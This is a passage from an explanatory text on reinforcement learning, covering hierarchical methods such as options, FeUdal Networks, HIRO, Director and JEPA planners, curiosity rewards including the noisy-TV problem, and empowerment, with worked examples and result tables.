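Here k is the number of steps the option took, R is the discounted reward collected on the way, s′ is the state where it stopped, and the maximum is over the options o′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose "leave the room" takes five steps and earns no reward, and the best option from the doorway has an estimated value of 10. With γ at 0.9, the estimate for "leave the room" moves towards 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. This takes one correction, while the simplest step-by-step method would need five corrections to carry the value back across the same five steps.

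Someone still has to choose doorways as subgoals. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers usually supplied the subgoals themselves, along with a separate reward that taught the lower level to reach them. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup published the option-critic, which learns the options and how to choose between them at the same time, using only the task reward.

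Systems of this kind tend to collapse in one of two ways. Either a single option grows until it covers the whole task, or the upper level switches options at every step, so each option shrinks to a single action. Both result in an ordinary policy with no subgoals. The task reward doesn't penalise this, because an agent can do anything without options that it can do with them. Designers usually respond by adding a term to the training objective that favours several options of longer duration. This works, but it restores some of the human judgement that the method was supposed to replace.

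Even well-chosen options reduce performance if the agent must always finish them. A robot halfway to the kitchen may get knocked into the hall, where another subgoal would be better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this reduction in a small grid world where the agent loses one point per step. They report results as the average number of steps to finish.

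| | Must finish each subtask | May switch at any step |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level optimised for finishing subtasks | 12 | 11 |
| Upper level optimised for switching | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first policy switch saves one step, and optimising for switching saves three more. Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level system, switching freely never harms an upper level that is optimal under its original rule. It can do harm in deeper systems, because the intermediate levels may pursue different rewards from the levels above them. One of their training methods keeps the agent committed while it explores and lets it switch freely after training, because commitment takes the agent to places it would otherwise miss.

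### Managers and workers

Instead of choosing from a fixed set of skills, the upper level can specify a state for the lower level to reach. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed this in 1993 as feudal reinforcement learning. Each level sets goals for the level below without specifying how to reach them. The lower levels receive no reward from the environment and are rewarded only for reaching their assigned goals. A lower level can therefore learn to walk to a window even if the window was a poor choice of goal.

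FeUdal Networks, which Vezhnevets and colleagues built at DeepMind, apply this to video games with two neural networks. The manager learns a compressed description of the game's state and outputs a direction in which that description should change. The worker chooses the actions. Its reward for following instructions at time t is

(1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed from i = 1 to c

where s is the state description, g is the manager's direction and c is the number of past steps considered (ten in the experiments). The cosine is 1 if the state has changed in exactly the requested direction, 0 if the change is at right angles to it, and −1 if it is the opposite. The worker also receives the game's own reward, which departs from Dayan and Hinton's rule, because a version without it performed worse.

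The manager learns only from the game's reward. Training shifts its output towards the direction in which the state actually changed when the return is higher than expected, and away from that direction when the return is lower.

The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must get past lethal traps to earn any points. FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A comparison network without a manager needed over 300 million steps to solve the same room, then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. Two of the learned subgoals roughly matched a ladder and a key that another team had specified by hand. But in *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, where long-term planning seems to matter little, a network without a manager did best.

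HIRO, a system from Google, does without the learned description. In Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the upper level asks for a change in the robot's own observations, such as its position and the angles of its limbs. The lower level's reward is the negative of its distance from the target:

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

If the robot is at position 2 and the goal is +4, the target is 6. A step that takes it to position 3 earns a reward of −3, and the remaining goal becomes +3. The lower level gets useful feedback from the first step, before the robot completes the task. The upper level sets a new goal every few steps and learns from the task reward collected in between.

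Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". In one task, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into the only path, so the ant has to go around it first and push it aside. HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts at this task, 99% in a maze, and 66% in a task where the ant must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. A single policy with no levels and a version of FeUdal Networks both made almost no progress. The comparison with FeUdal Networks is less reliable because the official code was not available and Nachum's team had to rebuild its main features.

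### Why the upper level's data go stale

The upper level learns what happens when it sets a goal for the lower level, and the result changes as the lower level improves. Early in training, the upper level might set a goal of moving the ant 4 metres to the right, but the lower level moves it only 1 metre before the ant trips. The system stores this as a record: goal +4, result +1, no reward. A week later, the lower level can cover the full 4 metres. Anything the upper level learns from the old record is now wrong, because the record implies that setting a goal of 4 metres produces only 1 metre of movement.

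One solution is to train only on fresh attempts, as FeUdal Networks do, but this needs far more practice, which is hard to get on a real robot. HIRO keeps the old records but replaces the goal in each with the one most likely to make the current lower level take the same actions the old one took. In the example, that goal might be +1. The corrected record then pairs a goal of 1 metre with a movement of 1 metre, which is roughly how the current lower level behaves. The recorded movements and task reward stay the same.

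Checking every possible goal would take too long, so HIRO considers ten: the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change. It compares the recorded actions with those the current lower level would choose for each candidate, and keeps the candidate with the smallest total squared difference.

The repair is only approximate. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that even with the new goal, the current lower level won't reproduce the old actions exactly. Its first step may take it to a slightly different place, and the differences add up. HIRO's results also suggest room for improvement. Without relabelling, the system did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks. On a simple apple-gathering task, it did better still when the researchers trained the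 lower level first and then froze it, so that the records could not go out of date.

Director, the system in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), avoids the problem by training on simulated experience. It first learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. The manager and worker then train on sequences that the model generates with their current policies. The data therefore always match those policies, but their accuracy depends on the model.

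Every eight steps, Director's manager picks a goal for the worker. In the model's own format, a goal is 1,024 numbers, which would be very hard to choose well, so another network compresses it into eight choices with eight values each. The worker is rewarded only for making the model's state resemble the goal. The manager's reward comes from the task, plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

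Hafner and colleagues placed the ant in four mazes and gave it only a first-person camera and a sense of its own body. It earned reward only while touching the goal. Director solved all four mazes, whereas Dreamer, a similar agent without a manager, solved only the smallest. This was a harder test of distant goals than HIRO's maze, where the system received the coordinates of both the robot and the target, and earned more reward as the robot got closer to the target.

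### Subgoals for search

Subgoals can also guide a planner that already knows the rules. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, built kSubS for Rubik's Cube, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and proofs of inequalities. It works as follows:

1. A generator looks at the present state and proposes several states that might lie k steps further along a solution.
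2. A lower-level policy tries to find the actions that lead to each proposal, and the system discards any proposal it can't reach.
3. A value function estimates how far each remaining state is from the solution.
4. The planner continues from the most promising state and repeats the process until it solves the puzzle or runs out of its search budget.

The generator, the policy and the value function all learn by imitating solved examples, not from reward. For Rubik's Cube, Czechowski and colleagues made these examples without an expert by scrambling a solved cube at random and playing the moves backwards.

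The success rate of kSubS depends heavily on the distance k. Zawalski (2025), in *Solving Complex Decision-Making Problems with Structured Reasoning and Planning*, reports that with a large search budget, kSubS proved 34.7% of inequalities when its subgoals were one step ahead, 89.8% at two steps, 89.6% at three and 82.4% at four. One-step subgoals don't shorten the search, and more distant ones are harder to predict and reach.

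The best distance also varies within a problem. *Fast and Precise* (2022) introduced AdaSubS, which learns several generators and can try the longest subgoals first, then shorter ones where those fail. It proved 95.7% of the inequalities. With a small budget it proved 59%, while no version with a fixed distance proved more than 4%.

Zawalski's later experiments help explain the advantage. When the researchers added random noise to the value function, an ordinary best-first search eventually failed on every problem, while AdaSubS hardly got worse. An ordinary search uses the value function at every step, so a few misleading estimates can send it the wrong way, whereas a subgoal search uses it only at the subgoals. The advantage nearly disappeared when all the training examples came from a single solver, probably because the value function then had fewer inconsistencies for the subgoals to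 skip over. Subgoals therefore seem most useful when a system's estimates of progress are unreliable, which is common outside puzzles.

### LeCun's hierarchical planning

The learned world models that LeCun prefers to language models also struggle with long tasks, because prediction errors compound and the search grows exponentially. In 2022 LeCun proposed a hierarchy of models to deal with this. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises the proposal as saying that an agent should learn to predict the world at several levels and timescales, and plan with these predictions without needing an explicit reward. The models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel.

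Working versions arrived in 2026. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, from April, uses two levels of planning. A person gives a robot arm a photo of the finished scene, such as a cup in its new place. The upper planner tries out sequences of large movements in its model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the photo. The first predicted state in that sequence becomes the subgoal. The lower planner searches for small movements to reach it. The arm carries out the first few, and both levels plan again from the new camera image.

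| Task | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulation: push a block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Simulation: push a block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Simulation: maze, goal 5 to 8 squares away | 100% | 100% |
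| Simulation: maze, goal 13 to 16 squares away | 44% | 83% |

The single-level planner fails with the cup because the arm has to move away from its final position to pick the cup up, which makes the scene look less like the photo. The upper level can plan past this temporary setback. It also chains together fewer predictions. To look two seconds ahead, the lower model may need 16 predictions and the upper model only one. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second, and the upper model beyond about one and a half. Success still fell as the goal got further away.

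*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that LeCun co-authored, gave each level its own compressed description, so that the upper levels can leave out details that change too fast to predict. In a test with a simulated ant in a maze, the top level retained the ant's position but not the exact pose of its legs. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four.

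Some of this improvement comes from a better measure of progress, because an ant can be close to the exit even when its legs are in the wrong pose. To isolate this effect, the researchers kept a single-level search and changed only the description it used to measure distance. In the three-level model, this search reached at most 22%, so most of the gain to 73% also required planning with subgoals.

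Adding levels doesn't always improve performance. On a block-pushing task, the three-level system did poorly no matter how much computing power it had. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of training data, because higher levels need longer recordings and the recordings of this task were short.

A learned description can also leave out information that planning needs. When the team trained on videos of real robots in many different rooms, the model kept the background, which is easy to predict, and discarded the robot arm. Plans made with it were useless. The team fixed this by also training the model to infer the arm's movements from successive states. So far they have only compared the resulting plans with recordings of human operators, and have not run them on a physical robot.

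Planning at every level is slow, too. According to *WARP-JEPA* (November 2026), the usual method starts with 25 to 800 candidate sequences at each level and refines them for 30 to 90 rounds. The paper replaces this refinement with a network that proposes good candidates in one pass, and the planner picks the best.

### The objective at the top

Nearly all of these systems learn how to reach an objective that somebody else chose.

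| System | What proposes the subgoals | What the lower level tries to do | Where the top objective comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options (original form) | Usually a person | Earn a reward for reaching the subgoal | The task reward |
| FeUdal Networks | A manager network | Move in the requested direction and score points | The game's reward |
| HIRO | An upper-level policy | Get close to the requested state | The task reward |
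| Director | A manager network | Make the model's state resemble the goal | The task reward, plus a bonus for novelty |
| kSubS | A generator trained on solved examples | Find the actions that lead to the subgoal | The rules of the puzzle |
| H-JEPA | The planner one level up | Find actions whose predicted result matches the subgoal | An image of the goal |

Better subgoals therefore don't add anything the top objective omits. Suppose the machine that runs the town's budget gets a manager and a worker. The manager may learn that finishing the ring road first makes all the other roadworks cheaper, a useful subgoal that no council member thought of. But the written objective still includes only roads, so it doesn't reward the manager for proposing anything for schools. The town may even end up worse off, because a machine that plans well can take more money from the schools than one that gets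 stuck early.

Each subgoal is also a small written objective that leaves things out. HIRO's lower level receives reward for reaching a position, regardless of what it knocks over on the way. If it pushes a block into the ant's path, the task reward falls and the upper level learns to set different subgoals, but nothing corrects it for breaking a vase that the task reward does not cover. A goal photo similarly shows where the cup should end up but not how carefully to carry it.

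*FF-JEPA* (2026) doesn't need a photo of the final result. Its upper level learns from successful demonstrations to predict the next subgoal. The objective is now implicit in the demonstrations, but people still decided which ones counted as successful. If they ignored spilled coffee, the system may learn to ignore it too.

Subgoals make some systems easier to supervise. Director can turn its goals into pictures, which show, for example, that the ant is heading for a purple wall and then for the reward. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow an agent's reasoning at the level of subgoals and correct it. This would help more with a robot whose next subgoal is visibly wrong than with the town's budget, where every subgoal looks sensible and the harm comes from what the subgoals leave out.

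Learned subgoals don't fully solve the problem of distant rewards either. The manager in FeUdal Networks has nothing to learn from until the agent first scores. Longer, more purposeful movements make the agent more likely to find a reward by chance, but in a large enough maze the ant could still wander indefinitely. Director therefore gives its manager a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which the agent can earn before it makes any progress on the task.

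## Curiosity as a reward for learning

Director's bonus for reaching unfamiliar states is a simple form of curiosity. Researchers add such bonuses when the task reward is sparse, meaning that most of the agent's actions earn nothing. Their standard test has long been *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game that FeUdal Networks played. To score the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, swing across on a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key, and loses a life after one bad jump.

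If reaching the first reward in a game takes 20 decisions with four options each, and only one sequence works, a player who chooses at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, a learner gets no reward to learn from. A designer could add points for each ladder, but would have to know the route. A curiosity reward doesn't require knowing the route, because the agent earns it for finding or learning anything new.

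### Rewarding something other than the goal

It may seem odd to reward an agent for anything except what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this can get the designer more of what they want. They kept the two things separate. Fitness, a term borrowed from evolution, measures how well an agent's whole life went. The reward is what the agent learns from along the way. The best reward function r* is the one that leads to the most fitness:

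r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. The "arg max" is the r with the highest average fitness.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness whenever it eats. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

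| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one included a penalty for thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

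The second experiment produced something like play. The agent had to open one of two boxes and eat the food inside at once, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so the agent spent that half of its life opening boxes. When food appeared, it could already eat at full speed, while an agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

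*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a bird that looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's location, and each time it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor.

| What the bird is rewarded for | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
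| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions it has not taken recently, and a little for eating | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for worms ate almost none. Its model of the world was based on the assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so the bird kept expecting worms where it had already found one, and got stuck. A reward for doing something different kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

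The curiosity reward helped because the bird was limited. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for such limits. In the box experiment, an agent with enough time and a stable world could have learned the best behaviour from the eating reward alone. A more capable agent may therefore need less of this help, since it can work out for itself that exploring would serve its goal.

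The experiments also don't show that an agent does better without an outside objective, because the researchers defined fitness and searched thousands of reward functions for the one that produced the most fitness. The designer of a real system can seldom run thousands of trial lifetimes and may not be able to measure fitness exactly. Evolution ran this search for animals. The researchers therefore see the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards as one of degree, since sex and childhood play both only predict reproductive success, though sex is more closely linked to it.

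### How to calculate curiosity

The simplest measure of novelty is a count of the agent's visits to a place. The agent might receive a reward of 1/√N for its Nth visit, so the first visit is worth 1 and the hundredth is worth 0.1. Counting works poorly in a video game, where the same room looks slightly different each time, so almost every image is counted as new.

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding surprise. The agent learns a model f that predicts its next observation, and its reward is the model's error:

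r = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖

Here sₜ is the agent's observation at step t, aₜ is its action, and the double bars stand for the distance between the prediction and what happened. Once the agent can predict the result of an action, repeating that action earns no reward.

Predicting every pixel is difficult and often pointless, because much of a picture, such as drifting clouds, has nothing to do with the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this by first training a network to guess which action the agent took between two successive pictures. To guess well, the network has to pick out features that the agent's actions affect, and it has no reason to keep the clouds. If φ(s) stands for these features, the reward is

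r = (η/2) ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where the designer chooses η (eta) to set the size of the reward.

The method that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* doesn't predict the future at all. It uses two networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change, so it turns each picture into a meaningless but fixed set of numbers. The second, p, learns to reproduce those numbers from the pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the remaining error:

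r = ‖p(s) − g(s)‖²

The error is small for pictures p has trained on many times and large for a room the agent has never entered. It works like a visit count, but it is also somewhat lower for new pictures that look like familiar ones.

Schmidhuber later proposed rewarding learning progress, which is how much the error falls. If f is the model before it learns from an observation and f′ is the model afterwards, then

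r = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖ − ‖f′(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed this idea for robots, which can also use learning progress to choose their goals.

Information gain measures learning as a change in beliefs instead of a change in error. Suppose the agent gives each possible world w a probability q(w) before an observation and p(w) after it. The information gained, in bits, is

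r = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

added up over all the possible worlds. If an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a box contains food and then looks inside, it gains log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Looking again gains it nothing. A toss of a coin that it already knows to be fair also gains it nothing about the coin, although it could not have predicted the result.

### The noisy TV

The coin toss shows a problem with rewarding surprise. Suppose a television screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The safest prediction is grey (0.5), which is wrong by 0.5 however long the agent watches. The agent can learn to predict a toy next to the television, reducing its error by 0.1 with each trial.

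| Trial | Error on the TV | Progress on the TV | Error on the toy | Progress on the toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error receives 0.5 per trial from the television forever, but only 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5 in total from the toy, so it ends up in front of the television. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives nothing from the television and 0.1 per trial from the toy, and it moves on once it has mastered the toy.

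*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze with a noisy television, rewarding them for prediction error as well as for reaching a goal. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Features like Pathak's can leave out things the agent can't control, such as drifting clouds, which is why Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls them an easy workaround. But noise may still get through when the agent's own actions partly cause it, as when the agent has a remote control that switches to a random channel. In the maze experiment, agents with such features slowed down too, which suggests that the workaround is less easy than Belikov says.

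Learning progress also has a practical weakness, because the agent has to estimate it from noisy data. Suppose the agent's prediction for the television drifts from 0.5 to 0.6. The error is then 0.4 when the screen turns white and 0.6 when it turns black. If the agent compares one trial with the next, a black screen followed by a white one looks like an improvement of 0.2, twice the real progress on the toy. Averaging over many trials reduces these false signals but makes the reward slower to respond.

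An agent rewarded for information gain eventually runs out of reward if it is learning about permanent facts, such as whether a die is fair. But if it is learning about the present state of the world, it gains information from every throw of a fair die, because it learns which side is up. Belikov calculates that each throw yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so the agent could keep throwing the die forever. He doubts that a better reward can solve this and suggests making energy scarce, so that the agent has to leave the die to find food.

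### Learning that earns less than playing

Even an agent that maximises its curiosity reward perfectly may fail to learn the most important thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the agent switches the machine on, it must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off its display. In play mode, it does not reveal this, but the display stays on and produces digits in random colours when the agent presses buttons. The agent already knows the display's rule and can hear the alarm in both modes.

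Inspecting is better for learning. An agent that has inspected can imitate the display by following the rule and picking colours at random. An agent that chose to play can never be sure whether a silent alarm is going to ring later. Yet many curiosity rewards favour playing:

- If the agent earns 1/√N for the Nth time it sees a symbol, the best strategy over 64 or more steps is always to play, because the display keeps producing a variety of symbols.
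- If it earns more for less predictable observations, it should also play, because the random colours never become predictable.
- The same is true if it earns reward for empowerment, the influence of its actions on what it will later observe.

An agent rewarded for information gain prefers inspecting to waiting if it discounts later rewards, because inspecting brings the information sooner. Without discounting, it has no preference, because with the example's probabilities both choices add up to 2 bits over an endless life. An agent that only waits also becomes almost certain, on average, about what the alarm will do.

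Viteri and colleagues also prove that a strictly better learning strategy always has a higher total information gain, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. The formula for information gain matters, though. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, identified by four yes-or-no facts. The agent can either learn all four facts at once, or learn three one at a time and never learn the fourth.

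| Reward | All four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Total change in probabilities | 1.875 | 3 |

The second reward adds up how much each probability rises or falls. Learning one fact moves half the total probability from the worlds it rules out to those that remain, which gives a reward of 1, so three such steps give 3. Going straight to certainty moves 15/16 of the probability once and gives only 1.875. An agent can therefore get more of this curiosity reward by learning less in smaller steps, which is a form of specification gaming.

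These proofs are about the best possible strategy for each reward, which a real agent may never find. But they show that more training won't necessarily fix a curiosity reward that favours the wrong thing.

### Curiosity in video games

Curiosity rewards had their best-known successes in 2018. Using random network distillation, Burda and colleagues' agent became the first to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without watching people play or reading the game's internal data. It occasionally finished the first level. The method rewarded the agent for seeing unfamiliar things, so it had a reason to enter new rooms even when they contained no points.

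The large-scale study removed the game score and rewarded agents only for prediction error. The agents learned to play many Atari games, got through more than 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, and learned to keep up long rallies when two of them played *Pong* against each other. The study's explanation is that people design games so that progress leads to something new. Mario players see the next part of the level if they survive, but return to a familiar place if they die. Few jobs are designed this way; an accountant who does the books correctly every month, for example, sees nothing new.

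In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) object that curiosity of this kind teaches an agent about its current surroundings but may not prepare it for others, and that the agent is still maximising a single number. The first objection is too strong where the new surroundings resemble the old ones. Pathak and colleagues found that a curious agent with experience of a game explored new levels of it much faster than an agent starting from scratch. The second objection is correct, but it applies equally to Zhou and colleagues' alternative, in which the agent maximises a measure of how flexibly it can rearrange its own knowledge.

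Researchers have continued to improve the rewards. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent rewarded for learning progress made headway in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. But the highest scores now come from methods that do not use curiosity as a reward.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that it is wasteful to train an agent to seek novelty. As soon as it learns to reach a new room, the room stops being new and the reward disappears, so the training is always chasing a moving target. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, searches for a good route first and trains an agent afterwards:

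1. Many copies of the game run at once, and each plays more or less at random for a few steps.
2. Among the copies whose player is still alive, the program picks the one with the highest score. If there is a tie, it picks the one whose picture is least familiar, as measured by random network distillation.
3. Copies whose player has died restart from the chosen position. If every player has died, all the copies go back to earlier saved positions.
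4. Every so often, the whole group moves to the best position found so far.
5. Once the search has found high-scoring routes, an agent learns to play by practising the end of a route first and then starting from earlier and earlier points.

| Method | Use of novelty | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation (2018) | Reward | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME (2022) | Reward | 9,429 | 7,821 |
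| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | Reward | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
| Go-Explore (2021) | Search | 43,791 | 6,945 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty (2026) | Search | 196,312 | 101,972 |

The search still needs the measure of novelty, and it failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed it. So the old formula is still useful for deciding where to look next, even though using it to reward an agent now seems an inefficient way to explore. The same method solved a large ant maze, with a reward only at the end, in 96% of attempts.

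This approach depends on being able to save the game and return to any earlier position. A simulator allows that, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass, and an assistant can't unsend an email. Curiosity rewards don't need saved positions, so they may still be useful outside simulators. The approach also still needs its designers' judgement. They had to decide what counted as failure, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* they added a rule to stop the search from exploiting a previously unknown bug. The method doesn't remove the noisy TV problem either, because random network distillation can keep rating random pictures as unfamiliar.

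### Do language-model agents investigate?

Today's most capable agents are language models that run experiments, search the web and write programs. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber (2026), argue that these agents do not explore curiously. A model's weights stay the same while it works on a task. It can try more varied ideas, search a tree of possible answers or look up old notes, but according to the paper, these methods only change how it samples from a fixed distribution and do not improve its model of the world.

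The paper sets five conditions for curiosity and proposes tests for the first four.

| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve these predictions during the task because of what it observes | See whether it improves more than a copy that lacks the observations |
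| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | Offer equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the more informative one |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the observations leave its context window, the text it can take into account at once | Clear the context but keep its stored memory, then test it again |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth predicting | None |

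An agent that meets the first four is curious about a problem someone has given it. The fifth applies only to open-ended work, where nobody has set the problem.

The paper's example is an agent that studies a new material. If the agent only samples, it generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, runs the experiment that would best distinguish them, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

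Some experiments can yield much more information than others. Suppose two hypotheses about the material are equally likely. One gives a 90% chance that it will crack when cooled, and the other gives 10%. Both give a 50% chance that a steel needle will scratch it. Cooling the sample yields 0.53 bits of information on average, while the scratch test yields none, because neither result would favour either hypothesis. An agent that chooses between the two tests at random will learn nothing from half of its experiments, on average.

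Some systems that researchers call curious do not meet the first condition. One method rewards a model for answers to which it assigns low probability. This encourages varied wording, but the reward does not depend on how the world responds. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, has a lasting memory of programs that work and reuses them, but it does not choose actions for what they would teach it.

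The most serious objection is that a model can learn within its context window. As it reads the results of its experiments, it can predict the material better, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two conditions, with some limits. They reply that the model still chooses its actions to complete the task, not to improve its predictions, and that it loses whatever it has learned when the observations leave its context.

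A network with fixed weights can still carry out a learning procedure on the text in its context, just as a program that averages measurements never changes but improves its estimate as it receives more of them. Curiosity in the ordinary sense also doesn't require lasting memory, since a person who forgot everything overnight could still be curious all day.

The remaining dispute is mainly about the third condition, acting to learn. A model that has to find out why a program crashes may well choose the test that best separates two explanations. Nobody can tell from its design whether it does so reliably, because any such calculation would take place inside the network. The paper concludes that curiosity has not been demonstrated in cases like this, which is weaker than its main claim that current agents lack it. It reports no results from its proposed tests, but it cites a 2026 study by Leon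 Engländer and colleagues, which found that agents often come across useful information in their environment and fail to act on it.

Some experimental systems come closer. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, favors actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly, and revises the list. It meets the first four conditions without changing the model's weights. Rewarding prediction error worked better there than rewarding learning progress, which was hard to estimate. Another team trained an agent to choose the observations that would teach a fixed model the most in context, but this worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment.

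No system yet meets all five conditions. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, but a mathematician had posed it 35 years earlier. AutoDiscovery comes closer. It looks for patterns in data without being given a research question and favours hypotheses whose tests most change the model's beliefs, but people still choose the datasets.

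## Empowerment and the discovery of skills

A reward for empowerment gives a curious agent a reason to keep acting after it has learned all it can about its surroundings. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe, so an agent rewarded for it seeks out places where it could do many different things. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain that it is meant to capture control over one's environment, which drives such as making money, leading a gang and staying healthy have in common.

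### Counting options in bits

The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one happened. The first term is high when the agent can bring about many different outcomes. The second term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known, so outcomes add to empowerment only to the extent that the action predicts them.

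Suppose a robot on a three-by-three grid can move up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it walks into a wall. Without noise, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes its moves can produce. From the centre, the four moves lead to four squares, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the robot in place, so there are only three outcomes, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore has an incentive to leave the corner.

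In the corner, a robot that picks its moves at random stays put half the time, so the entropy of its outcomes is only 1.5 bits. The formula uses the maximum, 1.58 bits, which the robot would reach by giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance. It doesn't have to move this way, because empowerment depends only on what the robot could do.

Suppose the floor is slippery, and half the time the robot slides in one of the four directions at random. It can still reach all four squares around the centre, but its choice of move is a much less reliable guide to where it will end up. Its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.45, and would be zero if it always slid at random. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore gains nothing from watching a noisy television, which can trap an agent rewarded for surprise.

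Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can miss some kinds of control. Belikov describes a case like a lamp that comes on only if two successive button presses differ. The first press has no visible effect, and an agent that doesn't remember that press can't tell what the second will do. Empowerment is zero over one press but 1 bit over both. Looking further ahead takes much more computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) reports that the difficulty of calculating mutual information had so far limited the method to simple cases.

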